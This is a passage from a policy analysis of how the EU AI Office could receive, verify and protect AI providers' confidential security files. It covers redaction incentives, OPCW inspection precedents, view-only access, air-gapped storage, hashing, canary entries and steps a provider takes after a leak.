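Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft Code, reportedly because of the burden on companies. In August 2025, the head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned large technology companies that weakening Americans' data security to satisfy a foreign government could break American law. That warning was mainly about encryption and online speech, but a provider might cite it as a reason to send less to Brussels. That reason probably wouldn't satisfy the Code's redaction rule, because the FTC enforces consumer protection law, not national security law.

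The clearest written sign of concern is CCIA Europe's request for a strong cybersecurity clause in the Implementing Regulation. The request shows that technology companies' representatives thought about the Commission's security before the 2026 rules took effect, but not that any company had changed its documents.

The known disputes of 2026 are also ambiguous evidence that providers disclose less because they fear leaks. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, Anthropic offered access to ENISA. Letting officials use a model on the company's own servers is very different from sending them a description of its security measures, so the offer is weak evidence of how Anthropic views the Commission's security.

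OpenAI's decision not to file a formal report on the RubyGems incident can also be read both ways, since talking to the AI Office informally leaves less in writing for a thief to steal or an investigator to examine. OpenAI may also not have thought the incident met the legal definition.

The replies that OpenAI and Anthropic sent the Commission in late 2026 could provide better evidence, because the October attack was public knowledge by the time the Commission was assessing them. If officials found the replies vaguer than the companies' earlier documents, or if either company asked to deliver part of its answer in person, that would be the first direct sign that fear of a leak reduces disclosure. No such finding or request has become public.

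So far, the documented responses are that banks restricted their sharing after a breach and technology companies lobbied for better protection. We can reasonably infer that AI providers already put less detail in their files for fear of a leak, because they have a strong incentive to do so and would risk a fine by admitting it. But the press reported the banks' pause within days of the breach becoming a scandal, and no similar report about AI providers seems to have appeared.

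### Is secrecy an excuse?

Critics of industry secrecy would say that providers use the fear of spies as an excuse to avoid supervision. Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, makes a related argument about trade secrets in *Secrecy Without Oversight*. Gauci believes that Article 78 of the AI Act encourages "defensive opacity", because companies can claim confidentiality with little evidence while regulators have to show that they strictly need the information.

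Gauci's description fits providers of the most capable models less well than other companies covered by the Act. The Code's limits on redaction and the fines under Article 101 already provide part of what Gauci asks for.

Gauci's argument is more useful on who should decide whether a provider can withhold information. Gauci cites the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a data protection case about credit scoring. The court held that a company can't decide for itself whether a trade secret outweighs someone's right to an explanation, and that a court or authority has to weigh the two. By the same logic, a provider could argue that a page is too dangerous to send, but the AI Office or a judge would make the final decision.

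Gauci also distinguishes between publishing a secret and showing it to a regulator who must keep it. This distinction addresses most complaints about trade secrets, because competitors won't see what the regulator keeps confidential. But a provider that accepts this argument can still reasonably worry that its secrets could be stolen from the Commission's servers.

The banking case gives the critics some better evidence. In their letter after the OCC breach, the trade associations also asked for fewer and more consolidated examinations, which banks would have wanted anyway. They did link the request to security, noting that each examination involved about 100 requests for information beforehand and 75 to 100 more during it, a quarter of them duplicates. A year later, SIFMA's list of sensitive material included plans for replacing senior managers. SIFMA argued that the harm from leaking these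 outweighed "any examiner's need-to-know". A leaked succession plan would be embarrassing and might move the share price, but it wouldn't help anyone break into a bank.

The banks seem to have been genuinely worried about a leak and to have taken the opportunity to ask for other things as well. The OCC was breached, and the regulators themselves now treat detailed test results as too sensitive to collect routinely. AI providers will probably also combine real security concerns with other requests, so the AI Office should judge each request separately instead of deciding once whether a provider is sincere.

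### Telling caution from concealment

The most informative sign is whether the provider offers another way to check what it has left out. Suppose the AI Office asks about accounts that can read the weights without a second person's approval. One provider replies, "There is one. We would rather not name it in writing, but we can show it to you next week." Another replies, "For security reasons, we do not comment on access controls." Both have withheld the account's name, but the first has told the Office that there is a problem and offered a way to inspect it.

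The details missing from a file can also suggest why the provider left them out. A provider worried about spies would remove the location of a weakness, the names of staff and the thresholds that trigger alarms. It would have less reason to hide how many weaknesses it has or how serious they are. If a file describes the provider's equipment at length but never mentions a failed test, the provider was probably thinking more about the AI Office than about an attacker.

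When a provider withholds information for fear of a leak, the AI Office could ask who else has it. Large customers and insurers often want to see security reports before they sign a contract. If a provider has emailed a test report to 40 customers, it can't credibly claim that the Commission is too insecure to receive it. This applies only if the customers received the same document, and they usually get a summary.

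Timing can also suggest whether a provider's fear of a leak is sincere. A cautious provider should be willing to send the full description of a fault once it has repaired it, so one that still refuses six months later needs a different reason. It would also look suspicious if a provider sent detailed files for a year and first cited the risk of espionage in the week the Office opened an investigation. But a reported break-in at the Commission would be a good reason for a sudden change, as a break-in was for the banks.

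A provider that fears a leak should also want to know where the Office will store its file and who can open it. If the Office offers a safer channel and the provider immediately raises a new objection, its original worry becomes harder to believe.

A determined provider can fake most of these signs, for example by inviting officials to its offices and showing them only the well-protected part of its network. But faking them costs money and creates more chances to get caught in a false statement, so the signs still have some value, especially if several of them are consistent.

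### How vague files make supervision weaker

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why companies with good news should find it hard to stay silent. Suppose ten providers' defences score from 1 to 10, with one provider at each score, and each provider can either prove its score or send a vague file. If all ten are vague, the AI Office assumes each scores the average, 5.5. Providers scoring 6 or more then do better by proving it. The average among the rest falls to 3, so those scoring 4 and 5 prove their scores too. This continues until only the worst provider is still vague, and the Office can infer that it scores 1.

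Fear of a leak stops this process. Suppose a provider considers the risk of the details reaching a spy as bad as losing 2 points. At first, only providers with 8, 9 or 10 points find it worthwhile to prove their scores. The average among the others drops to 4, so the provider with 7 proves its score too, and then the one with 6. The remaining five have an average of 3. The best of them has 5 points and would be left with 3 after the loss, so it gains nothing by disclosing. The Office then can't tell a provider with 5 points from one with 1.

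The provider with 1 point benefits most from this, even if it has no fear of spies, because it can hide among providers that really do fear a leak. The model is very simple, and real providers also care about fines and their reputation with customers. But it suggests that the Commission's own security affects how well the AI Office can recognise weak providers, and that honest providers would gain from a safer way to prove their strength.

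Vague files can also make the information the Commission holds harder to protect. Each vague answer prompts follow-up questions, so details that could have stayed in one carefully written annex may end up scattered across correspondence, as can also happen when a provider explains an incident informally.

The case for the AI Office holding a file depends on what the provider removes from it. In the earlier calculation, the review lowered the chance of weight theft by 1 point and the possible leak added 0.2, a net benefit of 0.8. If the provider leaves out only names and locations, the review might still lower the chance by 0.9 points while the possible leak adds 0.05, which raises the net benefit to 0.85. If it leaves out the seriousness of its weaknesses and the repair dates, the review might lower the chance by only 0.1 points. The possible leak of the remaining details, such as which products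 the provider uses and where its data centres are, could still add 0.1. Holding that file wouldn't make the weights any safer, and the provider could reasonably argue that the AI Office shouldn't have it.

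## Showing security without handing over the details, and responding if they leak

The AI Office can check a page of a security file without keeping a copy. Chemical weapons inspectors have worked under similar limits since 1997, and their experience shows what the limits protect and the problems they cause.

### What chemical weapons inspectors leave behind

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention don't make or keep such weapons. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, where they could easily learn secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* therefore limits what leaves the plant. If inspectors need photographs, plans or other papers only for that plant, the plant may keep them "under lock and key" on site. The inspectors' reports may contain only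 facts relevant to compliance. Where practical, the OPCW also stores information in a form that doesn't identify the plant.

Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017), the country that supplies information decides how secret it is. An AI provider can't classify its own file. The OPCW also records who reads each document and when, and it gives the country 30 days' notice before a new staff member gets access. The AI Office could probably adopt the access records and the notice period without a new law. A provider might write more openly if it knew which officials could open its file.

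If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a *challenge inspection*. The inspected country must show that it complies, but under rules called *managed access* it may cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings to enter, instead of opening them all. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. In the United States, a host team stays with the inspectors throughout, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006).

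These limits can hide what an inspector is looking for. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was a Novichok, and a test limited to substances on the convention's lists could have missed it because Novichoks weren't added until 2020. Similarly, an auditor who checks only the security measures listed in the Code of Practice could miss a weakness they don't cover.

Outside laboratories can analyse samples more fully, but a sample may also reveal trade secrets. The OPCW reported that by the first review of the convention in 2003, members had still not agreed how to protect samples on the way to a laboratory, "despite intense negotiation". As of 2021, no country had requested a challenge inspection, so managed access had never been used in the situation it was designed for.

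Managed access also suits chemical plants better than AI providers. A plant can cover a machine that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The AI Office, however, is checking the provider's security, so a provider that hides its security arrangements may be hiding what the Office needs to check. A provider can usually leave out staff names and server locations safely, but not the seriousness of an unrepaired weakness.

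### The 2018 attempt to hack the inspectors

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence interrupted four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague who had parked a hired car at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. Equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks was running in the boot, with an antenna hidden under a jacket, according to the Dutch defence ministry's account in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). Russian hackers also targeted the OPCW remotely that April, and in May they sent its staff emails impersonating Swiss authorities, according to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*.

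That October the head of the OPCW (2018) reported no evidence that the activities the Dutch had observed had compromised any information. It isn't clear that this covers the remote attempts. Most of the credit also belongs to Dutch intelligence, which stopped the officers before they could seriously test the confidentiality rules.

If the officers had got in, they would not have found the plans that chemical plants keep on site. They might have found plenty of other material, because the OPCW has a central system for all its verification work, which its *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2022) describes. They may not have wanted plant secrets anyway, since the OPCW had just analysed the Salisbury nerve agent. Keeping papers at the plant doesn't protect the inspectors' own findings. Similarly, the AI Office's notes on which provider has the weakest security would still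 be in Brussels even if every provider kept its own details on its premises.

The OPCW has not gone back to paper since. By 21 April 2026, 42 of the 72 annual declarations it had received for 2025 had come through its secure electronic system, according to OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). But each country can choose between that system and the established ways of handing over documents (OPCW, 2025), while AI providers have to send theirs digitally in all but exceptional cases.

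### Reading the sensitive pages without taking a copy

Officials could read the most sensitive pages at the provider's offices or through a *view-only system*, which displays pages on their screens while the file stays on the provider's server. Either way, they could check everything in the file. At the offices, they could also ask an engineer to show them that the claims on a page are true.

A thief who broke into the Commission would find only the officials' notes. A view-only system protects less, because spyware on an official's laptop can record each page as it appears. But the spy gets only the pages the official opens, and the provider can see who is reading. At the European Medicines Agency, a staff account logging in at odd hours exposed the hackers. A provider could spot the same pattern on its own server, but it couldn't monitor a copy held in Brussels.

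The same log would show the provider which pages officials keep returning to, and so what they might be investigating. To hide this, officials could have an independent company run the system, or open some pages they don't need.

Visits take little staff time. If two officials visited each of seven providers twice a year, with three days on site and two days of travel per visit, they would spend 140 working days in total, less than two-thirds of one full-time job. The bigger drawback is that an official who thinks of a question in Brussels can't look up the answer that afternoon. A view-only system avoids this, but someone has to build and secure it.

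The Code (Samwald et al.) leaves some room for a view-only system. Providers must give the AI Office "access" to a Model Report, for example through a "sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office", and a view-only system could be that channel. But an appendix refers to the Office having "received" the report, and the Commission tells providers to use EU SEND. A provider therefore needs the Office's agreement before it replaces an upload with a viewing link.

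The European Commission's Implementing Regulation lets the Commission choose how a provider shares information in real time and invite the provider to suggest another method. The wording is broad enough to cover a viewing system, though the drafters probably had data about a running model in mind. The Regulation doesn't expressly allow officials to enter a provider's offices, so they probably need the provider's consent to read documents there.

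Officials who take no copy of a page also need to know that the provider hasn't changed it since their last visit. They can take away a *hash*, a kind of checksum computed from the page. It is practically impossible to produce a different page with the same hash. If the page matters later in a case, the provider hands it over and the Commission checks that the hash still matches. The provider should add a long random number to the page before hashing it, so that a thief who has the hash of a short page can't work out the wording by testing guesses.

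### An auditor who sends only conclusions

An independent firm could attack the provider's defences, give the details to the provider's engineers and send the AI Office only a one-page summary. The Office can learn more from this than from a long description of the defences, because a description can't show whether they work.

The page has to show how thoroughly the auditors tested the defences, because a bare statement that the defences are adequate is nearly worthless. The Office needs to know how many testers there were, how long they had, which systems were off limits and how many serious weaknesses remain. A thief could learn from the page that a weakness exists, but not where to find it.

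A test that matches the capabilities of the outside attacker described in the Code would take about 130 person-weeks. At an illustrative price of €8,000 per person-week, that is roughly €1 million per provider. The testers' notes would also be worth stealing, so the testers should work on the provider's computers and leave everything there.

Providers can hire such a firm now, but a firm that wants to be hired again has an incentive to be lenient. The Commission can instead appoint its own experts, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel, to evaluate a model without the provider's consent. It must consider any contracts these experts have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, which may count against many of the people who know these systems best.

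Sending only the conclusions conflicts with the Code's request for outside security reviews, unless the provider's contract with the auditor already keeps the full report confidential. The AI Office could also agree to hear from the auditor directly. The Code already lets outside model evaluators tell the Office directly what access and resources they had.

Nuclear disarmament poses a harder version of the same problem. An inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to confirm that it is real might learn how to build one. In 2007 the UK and Norway began developing an *information barrier*, a device that measures an object's radiation but shows the inspector only whether the object passed (UK government, 2010). They developed it jointly because the warhead's owner must believe that it leaks nothing and the inspector must believe that it isn't rigged.

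An AI provider and the AI Office could agree on a small program that queries the provider's access system and returns one number, such as how many accounts can read the weights without a second person's approval. Someone who stole the result from the AI Office would learn only that number. Someone would still have to check in person that the provider had connected the program to its real access system, because the program couldn't detect this itself.

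### Splitting the file

The provider can also send only part of the file, leaving out account names, server locations and staff names. The AI Office would get a numbered list of weaknesses, giving the effect, severity and repair date of each.

A thief who stole the Office's part would know the number and severity of the weaknesses. If the Office stored the list under a code, as the OPCW does for plants, the thief might not know whose weaknesses they were. But that works only if the list mentions no products, and even then the thief could guess the provider, because there are only about seven leading ones.

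Officials can check the list the way managed access allows for buildings, by picking some items and asking to see everything about them. The provider mustn't know in advance which items they will pick. Suppose the list has 20 weaknesses and the provider has played down three. If officials inspect five at random, they have a 60 percent chance of picking at least one of the three. If they inspect ten, the chance is 89 percent.

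This adds very little work, because the provider needs the full list for its own repairs. It also fits the Code fairly well, since a Model Report doesn't have to name staff. But if the provider receives a formal request for the names, it can withhold them only if the AI Office agrees.

### An unconnected system at the Commission

The Commission could keep the files on computers with no link to the internet or to its other networks. The AI Office could still verify everything it can now, and officials could still compare providers side by side, which is awkward when each provider keeps its own pages.

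A hacker who got into the Commission's personnel systems couldn't reach these computers from there, but a recruited official still could, and might find every provider's file in one place. Isolation also tends to fail, even when nobody is targeting the isolated systems. Intellipedia, the internal encyclopedia of the US intelligence agencies, records that viruses infected classified military networks in August 2003 and in March and August 2004, apparently through unauthorised internet connections.

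The file also has to get there, and providers normally have to send it over the internet. Encryption can solve this:

1. The AI Office creates a pair of keys on the unconnected computer. The private key never leaves it.
2. The Office gives the provider the public key, and the two confirm it by phone so that an intruder can't substitute another one.
3. The provider encrypts the sensitive annex on its own computer and uploads it.
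4. An official carries the encrypted annex to the unconnected computer on a disc and decrypts it there.

An intruder on EU SEND would then find a file that nobody can read without that computer. The disc could still carry malicious software across, so the Office should scan it and never bring it back.

The Commission would have to pay for the computers and a controlled room, and officials would have to go to that room to read the files. The Commission doesn't need a provider's consent to set this up. If it classifies the files, the system also needs accreditation.

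### Deleting the annex after review

If the AI Office takes 30 days to review a sensitive annex, gets a new one every six months, and deletes each one after the review, it holds an annex for 60 days a year, or about 16 percent of the time. A thief who breaks in for a single night will probably find no annex, but a spy who keeps access for a year will get both of that year's annexes.

If the Office deletes a provider's file after the review, it can still check everything during the review, but it can't compare versions later to see whether an old weakness has come back. It could keep a one-line conclusion and a hash of the file. Deleting the file itself is easy, but staff also have to find the backups and the copies in mailboxes.

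Article 78 requires deletion but sets no date, so a provider could ask for one. Before deleting anything, the Office should get the provider's written promise to keep the original, because the Code's ten-year retention rule doesn't list protections against theft among the records to keep. Incident records are covered by a separate rule and must be kept for at least five years.

### The entry on access to weights, again

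The invented entry on access to weights had three levels of detail, and each suits a different arrangement:

| What the entry says | Where it should be | What the AI Office can check |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised staff have access, and the provider reviews the list every six months | An ordinary upload | Whether the provider claims to follow the Code |
| Fourteen people have access, and outside testers found two weaknesses, one still open | The unconnected system, with deletion after the repair | The number of people, the strength of the test and the progress of the repair |
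| One account can read the weights without a second approval, and nobody would notice | The unconnected system, with deletion after the repair | How serious the open weakness is |
| The names of the fourteen people, the account and the storage cluster | With the provider | Everything, during a visit |

The third row lets the Office press for a quick repair while the most useful details stay out of Brussels.

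A visit to check the last row could take one morning. An engineer opens the access system, and an official counts fourteen people and one maintenance account with access. The official picks three of the people and asks for proof that the provider vetted them. Then the engineer logs in with the maintenance account and reaches a test file stored beside the weights, without anyone's approval. The official writes down "weakness confirmed, serious". In October, after the promised repair, the official comes back and watches the same login fail.

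If the provider refuses visits, an auditor could do the same checks. That is better than sending the names to the Office, though the Office then depends on the auditor having checked the right things.

### Must the Commission tell a provider about a theft?

No rule seems to give a provider a clear right to be told by a fixed date if someone steals its file from the Commission. The Implementing Regulation sets time limits for objections, evidence and fines, but imposes no duty to report a theft. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect the file, but does not specify what happens if it fails.

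Under Regulation 2023/2841, EU bodies must report significant incidents to CERT-EU and are also expected to tell users of an affected system, where applicable, how to protect themselves. A provider with an EU SEND account could argue that it is a user of that platform. The argument is weaker if the thief took the file from an internal folder the provider could never access.

The EU institutions' data protection rules require the Commission to tell people without undue delay if a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk. If Annex B leaked, the fourteen engineers named in it might therefore be entitled to a warning when their employer was not. They would presumably tell the company's security team right away.

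The OPCW has a clearer rule. Once its head decides to investigate a suspected breach, the OPCW must immediately notify the countries involved in writing. A chemical company still depends on its government to pass the notice on.

American bank regulators have promised to warn banks within 72 hours of establishing whom a leak affects. The AI Office could make a similar promise to providers, but when the period starts matters more than how long it is, because establishing who is affected can take weeks. In October 2026 the Commission needed four days just to confirm that it was under attack. Warning providers as soon as a leak is suspected would sometimes cause false alarms, and each would take the provider a few hours of work.

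A useful warning to the provider would include the exposed documents and their versions, the earliest date the intruder could have read them, and whether they were encrypted. It should also give a safe channel for the reply, since the intruder may still be reading the usual one.

### What to change first

Suppose a spy has stolen the most detailed version of the entry, with the names and the maintenance account. After saving a copy of the current logs, the provider should act in roughly this order:

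1. Close the open weaknesses. It disables the maintenance account, even if that stops maintenance for a few days, and connects the unwatched cluster to its monitoring.
2. Replace the credentials for every account and system that the file mentions, including any logins it has given to evaluators.
3. Warn the people named in the file, face to face where possible.
4. Change the alarm limits that the file describes.
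5. Search old logs for signs that someone has already used the information.

Fixing the leaked weaknesses comes before warning the staff named in the leak, because AI tools can exploit a weakness within hours, while a foreign intelligence service usually needs weeks to recruit someone. The staff should still learn on the same day that a flattering job offer or a message from an old classmate may be a recruitment attempt, and whom to tell about it.

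The log search should start from the day the provider sent the file, which may be long before the Commission noticed anything. If the provider sent it on 3 March and the warning came on 10 November, the provider has eight months of logs to search. It may have deleted the oldest ones by then, which is a good reason to keep logs from the servers that hold the model weights for at least a year.

If the provider repairs everything at once, the spy will know that somebody has discovered the theft. But leaving a weakness open so that investigators can watch who uses it is reckless if it exposes model weights. The provider can replace it with a decoy, such as an account with the same name that gives no access and sets off an alarm when someone tries it.

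The provider can't quickly change its data centres, chips or suppliers, but it could move the weights of an unreleased model to another site within a day. The weights of a model that customers are using have to stay near the chips that run it.

The fourteen people can't be replaced quickly either, but they don't all need access every week. The provider could limit access to four of them for a few months and require two approvals instead of one. It could also lower the limit on outgoing data and accept slower work until it has searched the logs.

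### Fake entries that reveal a theft

All these steps depend on somebody noticing the theft, which a competent spy tries to prevent. A *canary* is a fake entry in the file that nobody has an honest reason to use, such as a login for an account that doesn't exist. Anyone who tries to use it has probably read the file.

Canaries can also show which copy leaked. If the AI Office's copy names one fake account and an outside auditor's copy names another, the provider knows whether to contact the Office or the auditor when one of the accounts triggers an alert.

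Suppose a file lists three real weak accounts and three fake ones. A spy who picks at random has a 50 percent chance of trying a fake account first, and an 80 percent chance of trying at least one fake account in the first two attempts. But a spy who starts with a real one may never set off the alarm.

A provider that includes a fake weakness in its reply to a formal request from the Commission is giving incorrect information and can be fined for it. The provider should therefore get the AI Office's agreement first and tell only one or two officials, in person, which entries are fake.

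The AI Office could avoid this by planting canaries itself. It could put an invented provider's list of weaknesses next to the real ones and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens or copies it. That could reveal an intruder on the day of the theft, instead of months later when the spy uses the information. It would also catch an official looking through files without a reason.

Providers can also use a true entry as a canary once they have fixed the weakness it describes. After the provider disables the maintenance account, no honest user should try to log in to it, so any attempt should trigger an alarm. An alarm wouldn't prove that the leak came from Brussels, because an attacker could have learned the account's name elsewhere. The absence of an alarm would prove even less, because a spy who wanted only the data centres' locations or the staff's names would never try the account.
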